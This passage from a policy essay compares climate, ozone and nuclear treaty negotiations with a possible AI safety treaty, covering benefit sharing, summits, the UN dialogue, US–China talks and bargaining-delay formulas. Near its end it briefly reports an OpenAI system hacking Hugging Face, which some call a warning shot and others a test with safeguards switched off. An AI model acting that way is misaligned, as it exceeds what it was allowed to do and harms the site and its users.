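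The evidence for these conditions is a single clear success, the Montreal Protocol, which was also easier to agree on for other reasons. The sums were small. The fund's first budget was about $53 million a year, and the $100 billion climate goal was several hundred times as large even after inflation. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and they were already developing substitutes. The treaty was also worth its cost to the United States, as Posner and Weisbach argued. Pfluger doubts that governments could repeat the combination of affordable payments and credible trade sanctions for other environmental problems. He may be right about climate, but his argument also implies that payment works where governments can arrange both.

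### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a test

The NPT fits these conditions worst. Its negotiators set no sum, formula or new fund for sharing benefits, and at first a country lost little by staying out. They still finished quickly, and countries have mostly followed the treaty's central rule.

The United States proposed a first draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1965, and the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. In between, the hardest questions were whether NATO allies such as West Germany could share control of American weapons, and who would inspect European nuclear plants. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts with the article on inspections left blank.

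States without nuclear weapons asked for something in return for agreeing not to acquire them. Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives every party an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Mexico pressed for more, and the final text also obliges parties that can help others develop it to do so, with due consideration for the needs of developing areas. The nuclear powers also promised to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers at the time seriously considered using to dig canals and harbours, though none were ever dug this way.

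Later disputes over delivery of the promised benefits were serious. In 1974 India, which had stayed out of the treaty, tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on common limits on what its members would sell. Many developing countries inside the treaty saw these limits as a breach of Article IV, since they faced restrictions because of the conduct of a state that had never signed. In 1992 the group made full international inspections a condition of supply, so countries finally faced a clear penalty for staying outside the treaty, but it exempted India in 2008. Iran has long cited Article IV in defence of its uranium enrichment.

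These disputes did not undo the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons, but nearly every other state has kept its promise not to build them. The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed text, mainly over issues other than peaceful technology. In 2015 states disagreed over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and in 2022 Russia blocked the text over its wording on a Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russian forces had seized.

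A capped sum and a cost formula are therefore not necessary for every treaty. They matter most when a state would lose by accepting the core rule, as China and India expected to lose by giving up CFCs. Most states that joined the NPT had no weapons programme to abandon and were safer if their neighbours had none either, so the treaty was worth joining even without Article IV. The promise in Article IV also cost the suppliers little, because they wanted to sell reactors and could choose how much aid to give. That choice protected them from an open-ended bill, as a cap would have, but it led to decades of complaints from the recipients.

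The treaties also differ in whether the core rule applies before the benefits arrive. An NPT member that thinks it has received too little technology still may not build a bomb unless it withdraws from the treaty. The Montreal Protocol came closer to linking the two. Under its London amendments, a developing country that cannot comply because money or technology has not arrived can notify the other parties, who must then decide what to do, and it faces no penalty for non-compliance in the meantime. But the limits are already in force by then. Under the Pandemic Agreement, every part of the system for sharing pathogens and benefits must start at the same time, and no government can sign the agreement until the whole system is settled. When negotiators postponed the dispute over benefits to adopt the agreement on time, they also postponed the duty to share pathogens.

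## Benefit sharing in proposals and talks on AI

Several proposals for an AI safety agreement copy the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that accept limits on dangerous AI would receive benefits in return from the leading AI countries. Governments have not yet written such a trade into a binding treaty, but they have discussed access to AI at four international summits and at the UN. The United States and China already use access to AI to win partners.

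### What a leading state could share, and at what cost

A leading state or company could share the inputs that go into AI, the use of finished systems, or the money those systems earn. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) uses this division and lists computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods among the inputs. The Oxford paper *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) groups money and technology in a similar way but adds a third pillar, keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. A government could also offer other states a say in decisions, such as which tests a new model must pass before release.

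| Benefit | Example | Main cost to the giver | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | A share of AI profits, or a larger aid budget | The cash, and resistance from voters or shareholders | It can stop future payments |
| Model access | Cheap use of a model over the internet | Running costs and the risk of misuse | Yes, unless it has published the model itself |
| Computing power | Cloud credits or donated chips | Scarce chips that its own developers want | Cloud credits yes, chips hardly |
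| Know-how | Training methods, courses for engineers | Trade secrets and part of its lead | No |
| Seats in decisions | A vote on safety tests | Some freedom to act alone | Only by changing or breaking the agreement |

Money does the least to help a recipient build a dangerous model, although a government could spend it on chips. The obstacle is political reluctance to give it. In 2023 only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income. Companies might find it easier to commit early. Under the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal, an AI developer would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, before knowing whether it would reach that level. OpenAI originally capped investors' returns, with the excess due to its non-profit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap to attract more investment.

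Model access is cheaper to provide, since the main expense is running the model, but it can still be expensive for users. In January 2025 a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription came to at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. Companies could charge less there, as Netflix does, though customers in rich countries might disguise their location to get the lower price. Dennis and colleagues also warn that benefit sharing may be redundant, because prices are falling and people in most countries can already download capable models for free. If they are right, a government has no reason to sign a treaty for a model it will get anyway, so the offer would have to involve systems that leading states would otherwise hold back.

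Computing power is the most contested input because so few countries have it. According to the UN's scientific panel on AI, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. Chips are also of limited use without engineers, and reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 stayed there. A serious programme might therefore have to supply chips, training and electricity together, which would raise the cost and add points of dispute.

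The last column of the table matters to both sides. A provider that can cut off cloud access whenever it suspects misuse risks little by granting that access. But the recipient then depends on the provider's goodwill, and Dennis and colleagues point out that a country that plans around a benefit and then loses it may be worse off than if it had never had it.

### Sharing benefits and sharing power

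Some writers on AI policy distinguish benefit sharing from power sharing. If the United States gave Kenyan hospitals cheap use of a diagnostic model, Kenya would gain and the balance of power between the two countries would stay much the same. If the United States gave China a copy of its most capable model, or a veto over which models American companies may train, it would be sharing power. The distinction isn't sharp, because a large enough payment that the giver can't revoke also shifts power.

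The distinction matters because a safety agreement would require different things of different states. Kenya has no frontier developer to restrain, so a modest benefit might be enough to persuade it to join. China would have to slow or stop an industry that its leaders regard as a national priority. Money would be poor compensation if the United States then built a decisive lead and stopped honouring the deal, so China could reasonably ask for something that would protect it in that case, such as control over part of the technology. The United States would find that much harder to give than money.

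Dennis and colleagues describe how shared benefits could persuade a trailing state to leave a race or encourage it to keep racing. Suppose a state thinks it has a 10% chance of winning a race worth $500 billion, and that competing would cost $20 billion. Racing is then worth $30 billion to it on average, and it would stop in return for anything worth more. If it thinks the leader is only 50% likely to pay, the promised payment has to exceed $60 billion. If the leader instead shares technology that doubles the state's chance of winning, racing becomes worth $80 billion, and the state would need a larger payment to stop.

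This is an argument for giving rivals money or finished products, such as medicines. But rivals may trust promises of these benefits least, because the giver can stop providing them.

### How treaty proposals use benefits to attract members

Chips for Peace, a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe, takes its name from Atoms for Peace, the American programme that spread civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. A coalition of states, probably led by the United States, would regulate AI at home and keep high-risk models from spreading to non-members. Members would share benefits to make up for the burden of regulation. This ties compensation to the cost of complying, as the Montreal Protocol's fund does, but the cost of forgoing an AI industry is much harder to estimate than that of new equipment for a refrigerator factory.

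Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, go much further and propose that a single international laboratory be the only place allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above a suggested limit of 10^24 arithmetic operations and deny advanced chips to non-members. In return, all members would share what the laboratory produced. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis expect the first results to be scientific, such as new medical treatments. Giving one more country the formula for a drug costs almost nothing, so early sharing should be easy. Later systems might automate much of the economy, and members would then have to divide very large profits.

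Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that openness conflicts with security, because each additional country with access to the laboratory is another way its work could leak. They suggest letting every state join the ban while restricting the most sensitive research to a few states. Most members would then receive benefits without much power. They do not address whether governments could be persuaded to accept the ban.

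*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a more modest treaty. Developers could train models above a computing threshold only under strict oversight, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause work that it judged too risky. Scholefield and colleagues expect states to join mainly to reduce risk, with shared benefits as an added incentive, chiefly for countries not at the forefront of AI. They also review a proposal by Robert Trager and others in which an international body would certify states that enforce common standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. Combined with shared benefits, these trade restrictions would resemble the mix of payments and trade limits that helped bring China and India into the Montreal Protocol.

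A less demanding option would give access to AI without requiring members to stop anything. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would pool money from member states to buy or develop AI systems and distribute them to people whom companies serve poorly. The paper presents easing competition between states as a more speculative benefit.

Under any of these plans, members would have to agree on how much each receives. Dennis and colleagues leave open whether shares should be equal, depend on population or favour the least developed states. If the UN's 193 member states divided $100 billion equally, each would receive about $518 million. If they divided it by population, India would receive nearly $18 billion and Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, roughly $120,000. Each rule is defensible, and the difference for India is large enough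 that it could hold out for years.

### The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU endorsed a declaration at the first international AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England. It warned that the most capable models could cause serious harm and welcomed policies that would help developing countries build their own AI capacity. The United States and China both signed, so the reference to developing countries did not prevent agreement on a safety text, though neither passage required anyone to act or pay.

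The word "safety" then disappeared from the summits' titles. France held an AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Poorer countries' demands for access could explain the change, but the bluntest call to shift the focus away from safety came from the US vice president, JD Vance, who told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States then declined to sign the summit's final statement, which called for inclusive and sustainable AI.

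Britain also refused to sign, partly because it thought the statement did too little on national security. This is some evidence that a text about inclusion had displaced harder questions. But France, a rich country with its own AI companies, had chosen the theme. India gave development more prominence at the New Delhi summit, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* urged it to use the summit for specific forms of benefit sharing that would balance wide access with non-proliferation.

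All four summits produced voluntary commitments, so there was no binding safety rule for a dispute over access to delay. But attention shifted away from safety, and rich countries were at least as responsible for this as poor ones.

### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 as a yearly two-day meeting open to every member state. Participants exchange views and do not negotiate treaties. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

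Organisers spent six months consulting beforehand and received more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, Brookings Institution) reports that governments were the only type of participant to give top priority to capacity-building, which means helping a country develop its own skills, computing power and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. This is the clearest sign so far that access competes with safety for governments' attention, but ranking one goal above another does not make either a condition of the other.

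The organisers gave each subject a plenary, one on closing the divide between countries and the other on "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". Opening the session, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for wider access to AI for the billions of people it has not yet reached. He also said that any future agreement must prioritise safety, especially for children, according to *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

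In some cases the same help would serve both aims. Urvashi Aneja, who runs a research studio in Goa, told the Dialogue that "one of the least-discussed AI divides is the lack of oversight capacity", eTrade for all reported. A government can't enforce a safety rule about a hospital's diagnostic software if it can't test the software. If donors paid for a testing laboratory in Ghana, the country would gain expertise, and the laboratory could help check compliance with a treaty. It would also do little to help anyone build a dangerous model, which makes it one of the easier benefits to tie to a safety agreement.

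The September summary by the two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, described governments as converging on the view that countries need "capacity, not access alone", in the words of the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Teaching a country to build and regulate AI costs donors more, and gives away more, than letting its citizens use a chatbot.

After the session, Tanner and colleagues held a meeting of officials and experts under a rule of anonymity. Several participants thought that the UN panel's scientific report had widened the UN's discussion from capacity-building to safety and security. If so, governments that joined the talks out of interest in access also heard about risk. Others found the talks abstract. The next session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised any after that.

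### Proposals for a fund

Guterres has called for $3 billion to build AI capacity in developing countries, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*. In later remarks reported in GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era*, he said that he would soon send the General Assembly recommendations for a "Global Fund for AI" and that more than 20 countries had backed a separate network for sharing expertise.

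The sum is small compared with climate finance. Even if donors paid $3 billion every year, that would be 1% of the Baku goal. It is closer to the Montreal Protocol's fund, which the parties set at $695 million for 2027 to 2029, down from about $1 billion for the previous three years. Existing offers are smaller still. In 2024 the United States pledged $100 million towards AI access and training in developing countries, and its export bank approved nearly $8 million in loans and guarantees for foreign buyers of American AI between 2020 and 2023.

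In its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre asked the Dialogue for commitments "backed by financing & measurable progress". The request for measurable progress recalls the dispute in Antalya over the baseline for adaptation finance. Asking for a measure before any commitment is made may slow the start of negotiations, but it would spare the parties a similar argument later.

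Poorer governments also want a greater role in writing the rules for AI, according to a Reuters report carried in late September by Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). A fund would not meet that demand because it would not give them a say in decisions.

### Rival offers from Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are already sharing benefits outside the UN, mostly in return for political and commercial support. The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals with partners, and it had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026. In July the department invited bids for three grants of between $1 million and $50 million each, the first for a system to speed up shipments through Panama. China's World AI Cooperation Organization attracted 29 signatories at a conference in Shanghai the same month.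 Chinese officials present it as a way to help countries build up their own AI.

Neither offer makes access conditional on safety. The statement that the United States and 34 other countries signed at the Pax Silica summit endorsed what Tanner and colleagues call a "pro-growth approach". Participants in their discussion saw the Chinese organisation as largely for show, and some thought China had done more for other countries by releasing AI models that anyone can download.

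The American offer also shows how quickly a giver can lose trust. In the summer of 2026 the US government held up the release of Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. Many Pax Silica signatories then wanted assurances that they would keep access to American models. Governments that are unsure they will keep access will give less weight to any promise of it in a safety treaty, as climate negotiators do with promises of finance.

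American and Chinese officials also met in Geneva in May 2024, where the Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States did not relax its chip controls in return, but China's complaint about access did not block this narrow commitment, which required neither side to give up anything it wanted to keep. A limit on training frontier models would require both to give up far more, and the chip controls would be much harder to leave out of the bargaining.

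### The case for linking access to safety

Camelli and de Mooij (2026) argue in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the UN should deal with risks, rewards and rules in one agenda. They propose a roadmap with six annexes. The first would set up a common framework for testing frontier models, and the third would give countries access to shared computing power and data, supported by a voluntary trust fund or credits. They point out that more than 150 countries have no large AI computing centre and that 118 take no part in existing international AI initiatives, and such countries have little reason to enforce rules they did not help write.

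They also cite precedent, saying that work on climate change, migration and pandemics advanced only once governments had put scattered initiatives into a single framework with annexes. This is the weakest part of their argument, because the climate convention's annexes led to two decades of dispute and an unfinished annex is holding up the Pandemic Agreement. Their design could avoid the problem if governments were free to adopt the testing annex while still negotiating over computing power.

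*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2026) also draws on the climate convention, citing its principle of common but differentiated responsibilities as one precedent for building consensus on AI. An AI treaty could adopt the principle without the fixed lists of countries that made it so divisive.

A different argument is that poorer countries can bargain with what they are able to withhold. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) suggest in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that India could demand better terms because AI companies need its customers, noting that it was already OpenAI's second-largest market. They argue that past promises to share the gains from genetic resources and from space did little for poorer countries, and that the same may happen with AI if the United States and China treat access as a tool of influence. On this view, countries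 should link access to other issues because they will receive little otherwise.

India has leverage over companies, but it may not extend to a safety treaty. India could trade access to its market for cheaper models or local data centres without mentioning safety. It would have more influence over a treaty that relied on Indian regulators to inspect data centres, or one that a large Indian AI industry could undermine by staying out.

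### Whether sharing would slow a safety agreement

Several of these proposals and commentaries recommend redistribution as a way to get an AI safety agreement. None argues outright that it would delay one, but two come close.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) notes that spreading computing capacity to many states could make it harder to coordinate on using it responsibly. If three countries can train a dangerous model, an agreement needs three signatures. If donated chips raise the number to fifteen, it needs fifteen, and any one country can hold out. This is a reason to be careful about sharing hardware, but it does not apply to cash, medicines or supervised use of a model. The paper also supports giving poorer countries more computing power to reduce inequality.

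The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including every country gives the UN process its legitimacy but makes agreement on substance harder. A universal forum would face that difficulty even if no country asked for money. A small group of states could share benefits with outsiders without giving each of them a veto.

Dennis and colleagues list several obstacles to benefit sharing, including its cost, the rivalry between leading states and the poor record of aid promises. Those obstacles could delay a treaty if its members refused to accept limits until the benefits arrived. But governments have not yet tried to negotiate a binding treaty of this kind, so any claim that sharing would slow one has to rest on evidence from other fields.

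## Where the climate comparison holds for AI and where it fails

Governments have never negotiated a binding AI treaty that includes benefit-sharing, so the warning that benefit-sharing would delay such a treaty is based mainly on the climate record. That record is a good guide only where AI has the features that made climate disputes slow to resolve.

| | Climate | AI | Delay for AI, compared with climate |
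|---|---|---|---|
| Whose consent a first deal needs | Most large emitters, and at a COP every party | A few states with frontier AI | Less likely |
| What rich states would share | Public money | Mostly access, cheap to extend and easy to withdraw | Less likely over amounts, more likely over trust |
| Claims about past wrongs | Two centuries of emissions | Few so far | Less likely for now |
| Checking compliance | Fairly easy | Hard | Less haggling, but fewer real limits |
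| Misuse of what is shared | Rarely a concern | Serious for chips and know-how | More likely |
| What the limits cost | Cleaner energy can replace much of what is lost | Nothing else does the same work | More likely |

### Whose consent a first deal needs

Any of the roughly 198 parties to a COP can block a decision by objecting. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate advocate writes that "a dozen or two" states and a handful of companies matter for AI. In *After Paris*, the policy researcher Perlo (2025) says he thinks only a few countries, mainly the United States and China, control AI development, and that India, Russia and Brazil are unlikely ever to matter as much to it as they do to emissions.

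Suppose each government whose signature a treaty needs has an independent 5% chance of refusing. All of them would sign about 90% of the time if there were two, about 36% of the time if there were twenty, and almost never if there were 198. Governments influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but a treaty that needs fewer signatures gives fewer states the chance to hold out.

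The number may grow. The essay quotes researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, who argue that controlling which systems get built becomes harder as more developers become able to build them. Other countries already matter for enforcement. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Washington and Beijing capped training runs, they would need the governments that host those data centres to enforce the cap, and those governments could ask for something in return.

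### What the parties would share

Climate donors have to find new public money every year, whereas a company that has already trained an AI model can serve another country for little more than the running cost. Governments therefore have less reason to fight over how much to give.

Countries could still disagree over how to count AI access as aid. Suppose 10 million people in poorer countries receive a chatbot subscription that normally costs $20 a month, and running it costs the company a fifth of that. The donor could report $2.4 billion a year in aid, although the actual cost would be $480 million. Countries have a similar dispute over whether to count climate loans at face value. Drafters of an AI agreement could avoid the problem by having donors promise a service, such as a set amount of computing time, instead of a sum of money.

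Access is also easy to withdraw. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November that China's "remote access has been curtailed". The United States had not promised that access in any treaty, but other governments can see how quickly it was withdrawn. If that makes them value an American promise less, the United States has to offer more to get the same commitment from them.

Bessent also reported few Chinese orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence, and attributed this to China's efforts to develop its own chips. He has an interest in saying that the controls do not hurt American sales. But if he is right, the United States cannot get China to accept much restraint by offering chips of that grade.

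### Claims about past wrongs

Industrial countries had emitted greenhouse gases for two centuries before the climate talks began, and poorer countries believed they owed a debt for it. Frontier AI is only a few years old, and governments have brought no claim over it comparable to Vanuatu's on climate. They might later bring one over, for instance, lost jobs, the use of their citizens' writing as training data, or a cyberattack using a model that another state failed to control. Agreeing on liability rules would probably be easier before a disaster than after one, when each government would know whether it would pay or collect.

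Poorer countries do have a complaint about their future growth. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* reports a fear that limits on AI in less developed countries would keep them from catching up with larger economies. India and China made much the same argument about emission cuts.

An AI treaty could handle this better than the climate convention, which had no graduation rule. If the limit applied to any training run above a certain size, India would have no duty under it until an Indian developer reached that size, and would then have the same duty as the United States. Such a threshold would work like a graduation rule. It would also spare governments the problem Argentina had when it offered to do more under a treaty that had no provision for it. India could still object that the threshold protects countries that crossed it before the treaty began.

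### Whether anyone could check compliance

Governments can work out most of a country's carbon dioxide emissions from records of the coal, oil and gas it burns, but there is no measure that simple for AI. The former Spanish foreign minister Palacio warns in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* that AI output is hard to verify and that capabilities spread easily once they exist as software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

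A recent assessment at Anthropic shows how difficult an inspection might be even when the company has invited the inspectors. In 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks there studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's evaluators disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The same worry would be much greater with a Chinese inspector in an American laboratory.

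The United States and the Soviet Union had this problem with nuclear weapons. Fearon recounts that they negotiated for six years over a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on how many inspections the Soviets would allow. When an American envoy denied that inspectors would spy, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev replied that nobody can stop a mouse from going for cheese. In 1963 the two countries agreed to ban only tests that each side could detect without entering the other's territory. Reconnaissance satellites later made it possible to count missiles, and the SALT I agreements of 1972 followed.

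An AI agreement might also begin with things outsiders can observe, such as the location and electricity use of large data centres. Finding out what a data centre is computing would require much more intrusive checks.

In Fearon's theory, states that cannot check whether a deal is being kept either avoid bargaining or sign something vague. The recent US–China record fits this fairly well. At a summit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue in November, but Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, describes the summit as producing no major breakthroughs. On 19 November in Shenzhen, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had agreed that no major military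 operation should begin without human involvement. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how this would work.

They reached that understanding within two months of the September summit, so vague AI commitments need not take long. Better verification would make stricter limits possible, but it could also lead to long disputes over terms, as in climate negotiations, because states bargain hardest over deals they expect to last.

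### Misuse and the cost of restraint

Donors can fund a sea wall without worrying that the recipient will turn it into a weapon, but a government that receives advanced chips or training methods could use them to build a dangerous model, much as India used a civilian reactor for its 1974 nuclear test. Parties to an AI treaty that shared hardware or know-how would therefore also have to negotiate which capabilities are safe to share, and the most useful ones are often the least safe. A tool for reading chest scans is safer to share, but it gives a government less reason to accept the treaty's limits.

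Countries may also have to give up more to restrain AI than to cut emissions, because AI may have fewer substitutes. A country that closes a coal plant can buy wind turbines and still have electricity, but a country that forgoes a more capable AI model may have no other way to get the same research done. The climate advocate draws a different contrast, observing that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, whereas AI's expected benefits are large and its developers are pursuing them. This understates the benefits of coal and oil, which powered the growth of every industrial economy. If governments think they would give up more by restraining AI, the surplus from a treaty is smaller and fewer divisions of it will satisfy everyone.

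### Power between two states, or money between rich and poor

If the hardest AI dispute is over power between the United States and China, leaving redistribution out of a treaty would remove only a smaller obstacle.

Fearon distinguishes disputes over power from ordinary bargaining. In a dispute over power, which he calls a relative-gains problem, a state refuses every possible division of the gains because it fears that the other will use its share to threaten or extort it later. He argues that the problem arises because the other state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength. If it could, the first state would sign. He found little evidence of such fears in the trade disputes he reviewed, where governments mostly wanted better terms.

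There is more evidence of such fears in AI. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen. Palacio writes that each country believes falling behind would leave it militarily, economically or politically vulnerable. A government that believes this will not accept money to give up its lead.

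Distributive disputes can be slow to settle even when nobody is asking for aid, as in the Cold War. In a 1955 memo, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American arms production indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". He preferred to wait for better terms. SALT I came seventeen years later. Verification caused part of that delay, but Fearon argues that in the 1950s the larger obstacle was disagreement over the terms on which the arms race would end.

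The two governments do bargain over money, but this has not stopped them from agreeing on AI. The Shenzhen summit also covered tariffs and farm purchases, and the tariff cuts were still unfinished when Bessent described the AI understanding. The advocate's essay argues that climate campaigners were mostly wrong about China, which refused binding targets for years and now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. But China changed partly because clean energy became a profitable industry, and a limit on AI training would give it no comparable product to sell.

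The positions may also be less fixed than talk of a race implies. At the September summit, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). A trailing state has reason to favour limits that slow the leading state, so this doesn't show that Xi would accept the same limits if China were ahead.

The hardest climate disputes were not mainly about aid. The US Senate objected to Kyoto over competition with China and India. Perlo compares that dispute to the AI race, but notes that it lacked the same national security fears. Climate diplomacy is therefore a better precedent for the dispute between the US and China over AI than a focus on climate finance suggests.

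Power is probably the harder issue for a first agreement because it divides the two states the agreement most needs. Money would matter more later, if developers in many more countries could train dangerous models or if enforcing limits required wide cooperation.

### Fearon's formula applied to an AI race

In Fearon's model, the average wait is about 13.3 years with a gap of 0.8 between the rival deals, a discount rate of 5% and a yearly cost of 0.5 to each state from having no deal. A dangerous race might cost much more. If each state loses 2 a year, or twice the treaty's total yearly gain, the average wait is:

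T = 0.8 / (0.05 × [1 + 2 + 2 − 0.8]) = 0.8 / 0.21 ≈ 3.8 years

Rapid AI progress could shorten the wait for an agreement further by making its terms less durable. If new technology had a 20% chance each year of making the deal irrelevant, states would discount its future gains by about 25% a year instead of 5%, and would have less reason to hold out for slightly better terms.

| | Cost of no deal: 0.5 each | Cost of no deal: 2 each |
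|---|---|---|
| Terms expected to last (r = 0.05) | 13.3 years | 3.8 years |
| Terms may soon be obsolete (r = 0.25) | 2.7 years | 0.8 years |

But the same impatience makes the deal harder to keep. Fearon derives the longest time that cheating can go undetected before a state prefers to cheat:

L = (1/r) × ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

Here a is what a state gains in each year of undetected cheating, c is its yearly cost once the deal collapses, and z is its share under the deal. For the state with the worse share (z = 0.1), if c = 2 and a = 5, the deal survives as long as the other side would discover a violation within 7.1 years at r = 0.05, or 1.4 years at r = 0.25. If secretly training a more powerful model raises a to 20, those limits fall to two years and about five months, respectively. METR's work at one company that had invited it in took eleven weeks.

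The formula fails if the leader expects to gain from having no deal. Suppose the leading state values the race at 0.5 a year, so that its cost is −0.5, while the trailing state still loses 2. The formula's average wait of 9.4 years is then meaningless, because the leader would get only 0.1 a year by conceding and so never concedes. If the leader can get 0.9 a year under its preferred deal, it will sign that deal, and the trailing state should accept at once. If the leader expects more than 0.9 a year from winning, it will reject both deals.

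Both governments might also expect to win. If each is wrong about its chances, neither will concede until events change its mind. The result would look like a long bargaining dispute, even though each side thinks it is better off without a deal. In that case, better shared information about the two countries' capabilities would help more than a new formula for dividing the gains.

The trailing state also has to believe that the leader will keep its promise. At a 5% discount rate, a share of 0.1 a year is worth 2 today if the deal lasts. If there is a 20% chance each year that the leader becomes strong enough to stop honouring it, that share is worth only 0.4, before counting any harm the leader might do afterwards. Deals normally last because both sides will stop cooperating if one cheats, but that threat fails if cheating lets one side win outright. Fearon makes this point about civil wars,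 where a faction that breaks a peace settlement can permanently weaken its opponents, leaving them unable to punish it.

Offering more money doesn't solve this, because the trailing state would also doubt that the extra payments would arrive. Small, reversible steps might help. For example, China could pause some training without dismantling its laboratories while the United States delivered the agreed benefits in instalments, so that neither would lose much if the other stopped complying.

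### Eight years at the current pace of AI

Governments took eight years, from Bali in 2007 to Paris in 2015, to negotiate a climate agreement that covered every country. Eight years before November 2026, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-2, a language model that is very weak by current standards.

METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. Its best estimate is that scores on a combined benchmark index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The evaluators tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's own contribution to research, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year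 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

The estimate falls to 1.4 when it covers models from all developers. The table converts the length of some negotiations into years of progress at the earlier pace, assuming the current rate stays constant.

| Length of talks | Progress at 1.4 times the earlier pace | Progress at 1.9 times |
|---|---|---|
| 15 months (the ozone fund) | 1.8 years | 2.4 years |
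| 3 years (roughly the NPT) | 4.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 3.8 years (the formula with high costs) | 5.3 years | 7.2 years |
| 8 years (Bali to Paris) | 11.2 years | 15.2 years |

Nobody can know whether the rate will hold for eight years, and the ability to do well-defined tasks is only part of what makes a model useful or dangerous. But even a treaty negotiated quickly by diplomatic standards might arrive several generations of models late. Delay in climate talks does harm too, but governments can make up for some of the lost time with deeper cuts, whereas they cannot recall a dangerous model that people around the world have already downloaded.

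The speed of AI development also affects treaty drafting. Governments could tolerate an outdated Annex I for two decades, but a fixed computing threshold might be obsolete before an AI treaty entered into force, so they would need a technical body with the power to revise it.

Speed alone will not force governments to settle. Fearon recounts that negotiators in 1960s trade talks ignored their own deadlines and made their key concessions only when the US president's authority from Congress was about to expire. AI negotiations have no such legal deadline. The climate advocate's essay also warns against waiting for a crisis, since floods and heatwaves have rarely produced a political response proportionate to the damage. It cites an OpenAI system's hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Many people took the hack as a warning shot, while others replied that it was a test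 with the safeguards deliberately switched off. The essay predicts that attention will move on unless a wider movement keeps up the pressure.

### Lessons that other writers draw from climate

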